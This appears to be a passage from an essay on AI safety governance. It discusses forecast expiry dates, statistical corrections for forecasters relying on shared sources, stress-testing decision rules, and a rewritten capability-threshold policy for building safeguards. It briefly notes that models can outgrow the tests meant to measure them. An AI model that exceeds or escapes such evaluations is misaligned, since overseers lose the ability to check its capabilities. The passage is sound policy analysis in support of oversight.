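Expiry dates prevent people from relying on an old estimate just because nobody has replaced it. If a forecast made six months ago gave 24 months, 18 remain if progress has kept to the assumed pace. If progress has been twice as fast, what remains is only 12 months' worth of progress at the originally assumed pace. METR's template comes close to an expiry date by requiring a full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It also requires a developer to halt frontier development if it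 can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches its model's capabilities.

Forecasters can satisfy an expiry rule by republishing the old number, so they should also have to explain what has changed. Expiry dates should be staggered, because the rule can itself cause a joint revision if every forecast expires on the same day.

### Correcting for shared information

Before averaging forecasts, a user can trace them to their sources. Suppose five forecasters rely on the same report and say 12 months, while a sixth relies on revenue data and says 24. The plain average is 14 months. Counting the five as one forecast gives 18 months, which isn't necessarily better, because the report may be the best evidence available.

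A more useful test is to remove each source in turn and see whether the decision changes. A developer with a 21-month margin starts under either average when the report is included, but waits when it is removed, because the forecast is then 24 months. Since the decision depends on the report, the developer should check it before consulting more forecasters. This test works only if forecasters disclose their sources, and some may not know how much a widely read report has influenced them.

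Statistical corrections require forecasters to answer one extra question. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask people for their own estimate and also for their guess of everyone else's average. Suppose all forecasters have read a report that points to 24 months. Each also has private evidence, which averages 12 months, the true figure. They weight the report and their private evidence equally, so their forecasts average 18 months. Each forecaster knows that the others have read the report, but expects their private evidence to agree with his or her own forecast. The forecasters therefore typically guess that the average is 21 months, halfway between 24 and 18.

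The difference between 18 and 21 reveals the pull of the shared report. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, moves the average by that difference, away from the guess:

18 + (18 − 21) = 15

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves the average twice as far, to 12, which is the true value. The correction is exact here because the forecasters weight the two kinds of evidence equally. If they gave their private evidence 80 percent of the weight, their average would be 14.4 and Rilling's correction would overshoot to 10.6, which is still closer to the truth than 14.4. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd of this kind, doubling is the largest correction that doesn't risk a larger expected squared error than the plain average.

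Rilling's correction beat the plain average in all twelve sets of experiments, which included tasks such as guessing calories, grocery prices and basketball results. It reduced the typical error for calories by 9 percent. But the improvement was not statistically significant in a coin-tossing experiment where all the better-informed people had seen the same extra tosses. AI forecasters who have all read the same METR report are in much the same position. No correction of this kind can remove an error that is also present in the private evidence.

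Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, choose between answers by also asking people to predict how others will answer. They asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but expected to be in the minority. Fewer people said yes than the group had predicted, so the method chooses no. Across 490 questions, choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted produced 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

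The same study shows how voting can amplify shared knowledge. For a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. All the panellists knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that fact once for each panellist.

A survey of AI developers could use this method to notice a lone warning. Suppose one of five developers expects a dangerous ability within a year, while the group had predicted that only 5 percent would. At 20 percent, that answer is surprisingly popular, and it may come from a developer with an unreleased model. Five answers are too few to settle the question, and developers could manipulate the result by lying about what they expect others to say. Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring answers to reward honesty. The result is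 better used as a reason to investigate than as a replacement for the median.

### Moving every input at once

A stress test can show how much a rule would force people to do at once. Suppose the fund with fifty equal holdings from the earlier example must sell any share priced above 15 times forecast earnings, and each is now priced at 12 times. If analysts cut one company's forecast by 30 percent, its ratio rises to 17.1 and the fund sells 2 percent of its portfolio. If they cut all fifty forecasts by 30 percent together, the fund has to sell everything, which testing the companies one by one would not show.

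Orphanides and Williams ran a test of this kind by increasing the errors in both natural rates together while preserving the historical correlations between those errors and other shocks. When they tripled the errors, the rule that looked best with perfect estimates scored 22 times as badly as the difference rule.

An AI developer should revise its lead time as well as its forecasts. If every developer learns in the same week that a danger is close, they will all want the same security specialists and outside evaluators. That competition might lengthen a 9-month lead time to 12 months, which would raise the margin from 21 months to 27.

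The hardest part is deciding how large a revision to test. A fund that had tested its rule against the 2008 cut, then the largest on record, would have faced a slightly larger one in 2020. Underestimating errors is much worse than overestimating them, so the test should use a revision larger than any on record.

### A capability threshold, rewritten

Suppose a developer has the following rule: "We will start building safeguards when the industry forecast puts the dangerous ability 12 months away." The forecast is a pooled one like the EU proposal. The safeguards take 9 months, of which planning takes 3 and building takes 6. An improved rule could read:

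1. The industry survey asks forecasters every six months when a model will first have the ability if nobody slows development. It also asks for their main sources and their guess of the average answer. The organisers publish every answer with its date.
2. We make our own forecast every three months. We plan for the earliest of our forecast, the survey median, and the median without the answers that depend on the most-used source. We subtract the time since each forecast was made, and discard forecasts more than six months old. If none remains, we act as if the ability were 21 months away.
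3. When the planning forecast falls to 30 months, we design the safeguards and reserve suppliers and evaluators. When it falls to 21 months, we build.
4. If new forecasts bring the expected date forward by more than three months between quarterly reviews, we test our best model again within 30 days. We also start building at 30 months instead of 21 until a review passes without such a change.
5. If the planning forecast is above 36 months at two reviews in a row, we may stop building, but we keep finished safeguards in working order.
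6. We test our best model, released or not, every three months and whenever effective compute has doubled. If it reaches an alert level set below the dangerous one, or if our tests can't rule this out, we neither deploy it nor train it further until the safeguards work. No forecast can override this clause.
7. Once a year, we calculate what would happen if every forecast halved and the lead time grew by three months. We publish how long we would have to hold a model back.

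Suppose the forecast stays at 24 months, then drops to 5. Under the old rule, the developer starts with 5 months left and has no safeguards for the first 4 months after the ability arrives. Under the new rule, it has already finished planning, so the safeguards take only 6 more months and are 1 month late. Under the sixth clause, the developer delays the product by that month, and probably by longer, because the model will reach the alert level before the dangerous one.

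Under the new rule, a developer's safeguards can still be late. If its planning forecast is 32 months, it hasn't started work on them. In the annual test, the forecast halves to 16 months and the lead time grows to 12 months. With a 3-month lag and a doubled pace, the safeguards are 12 − (16 − 3)/2 = 5.5 months late, so the developer has to hold its model back for at least that long. It may be unwilling to do so while competitors continue, which is why Anthropic gave up its own commitment to pause.

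The rule is also more wasteful in ordinary times. If progress never speeds up, the finished safeguards go unused for at least nine months, and planning for the earliest of three forecasts makes false alarms more common. A developer that finds this too cautious should lower k and keep the measured limit in the sixth clause.

That clause is also the hardest to follow, because models can become too capable for the tests to measure, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5. If no test can rule out the ability, the developer has to hold back every new model, including harmless ones, until the safeguards work. Harder tests also take time to design, so that work should begin at the 30-month stage, along with planning the safeguards.
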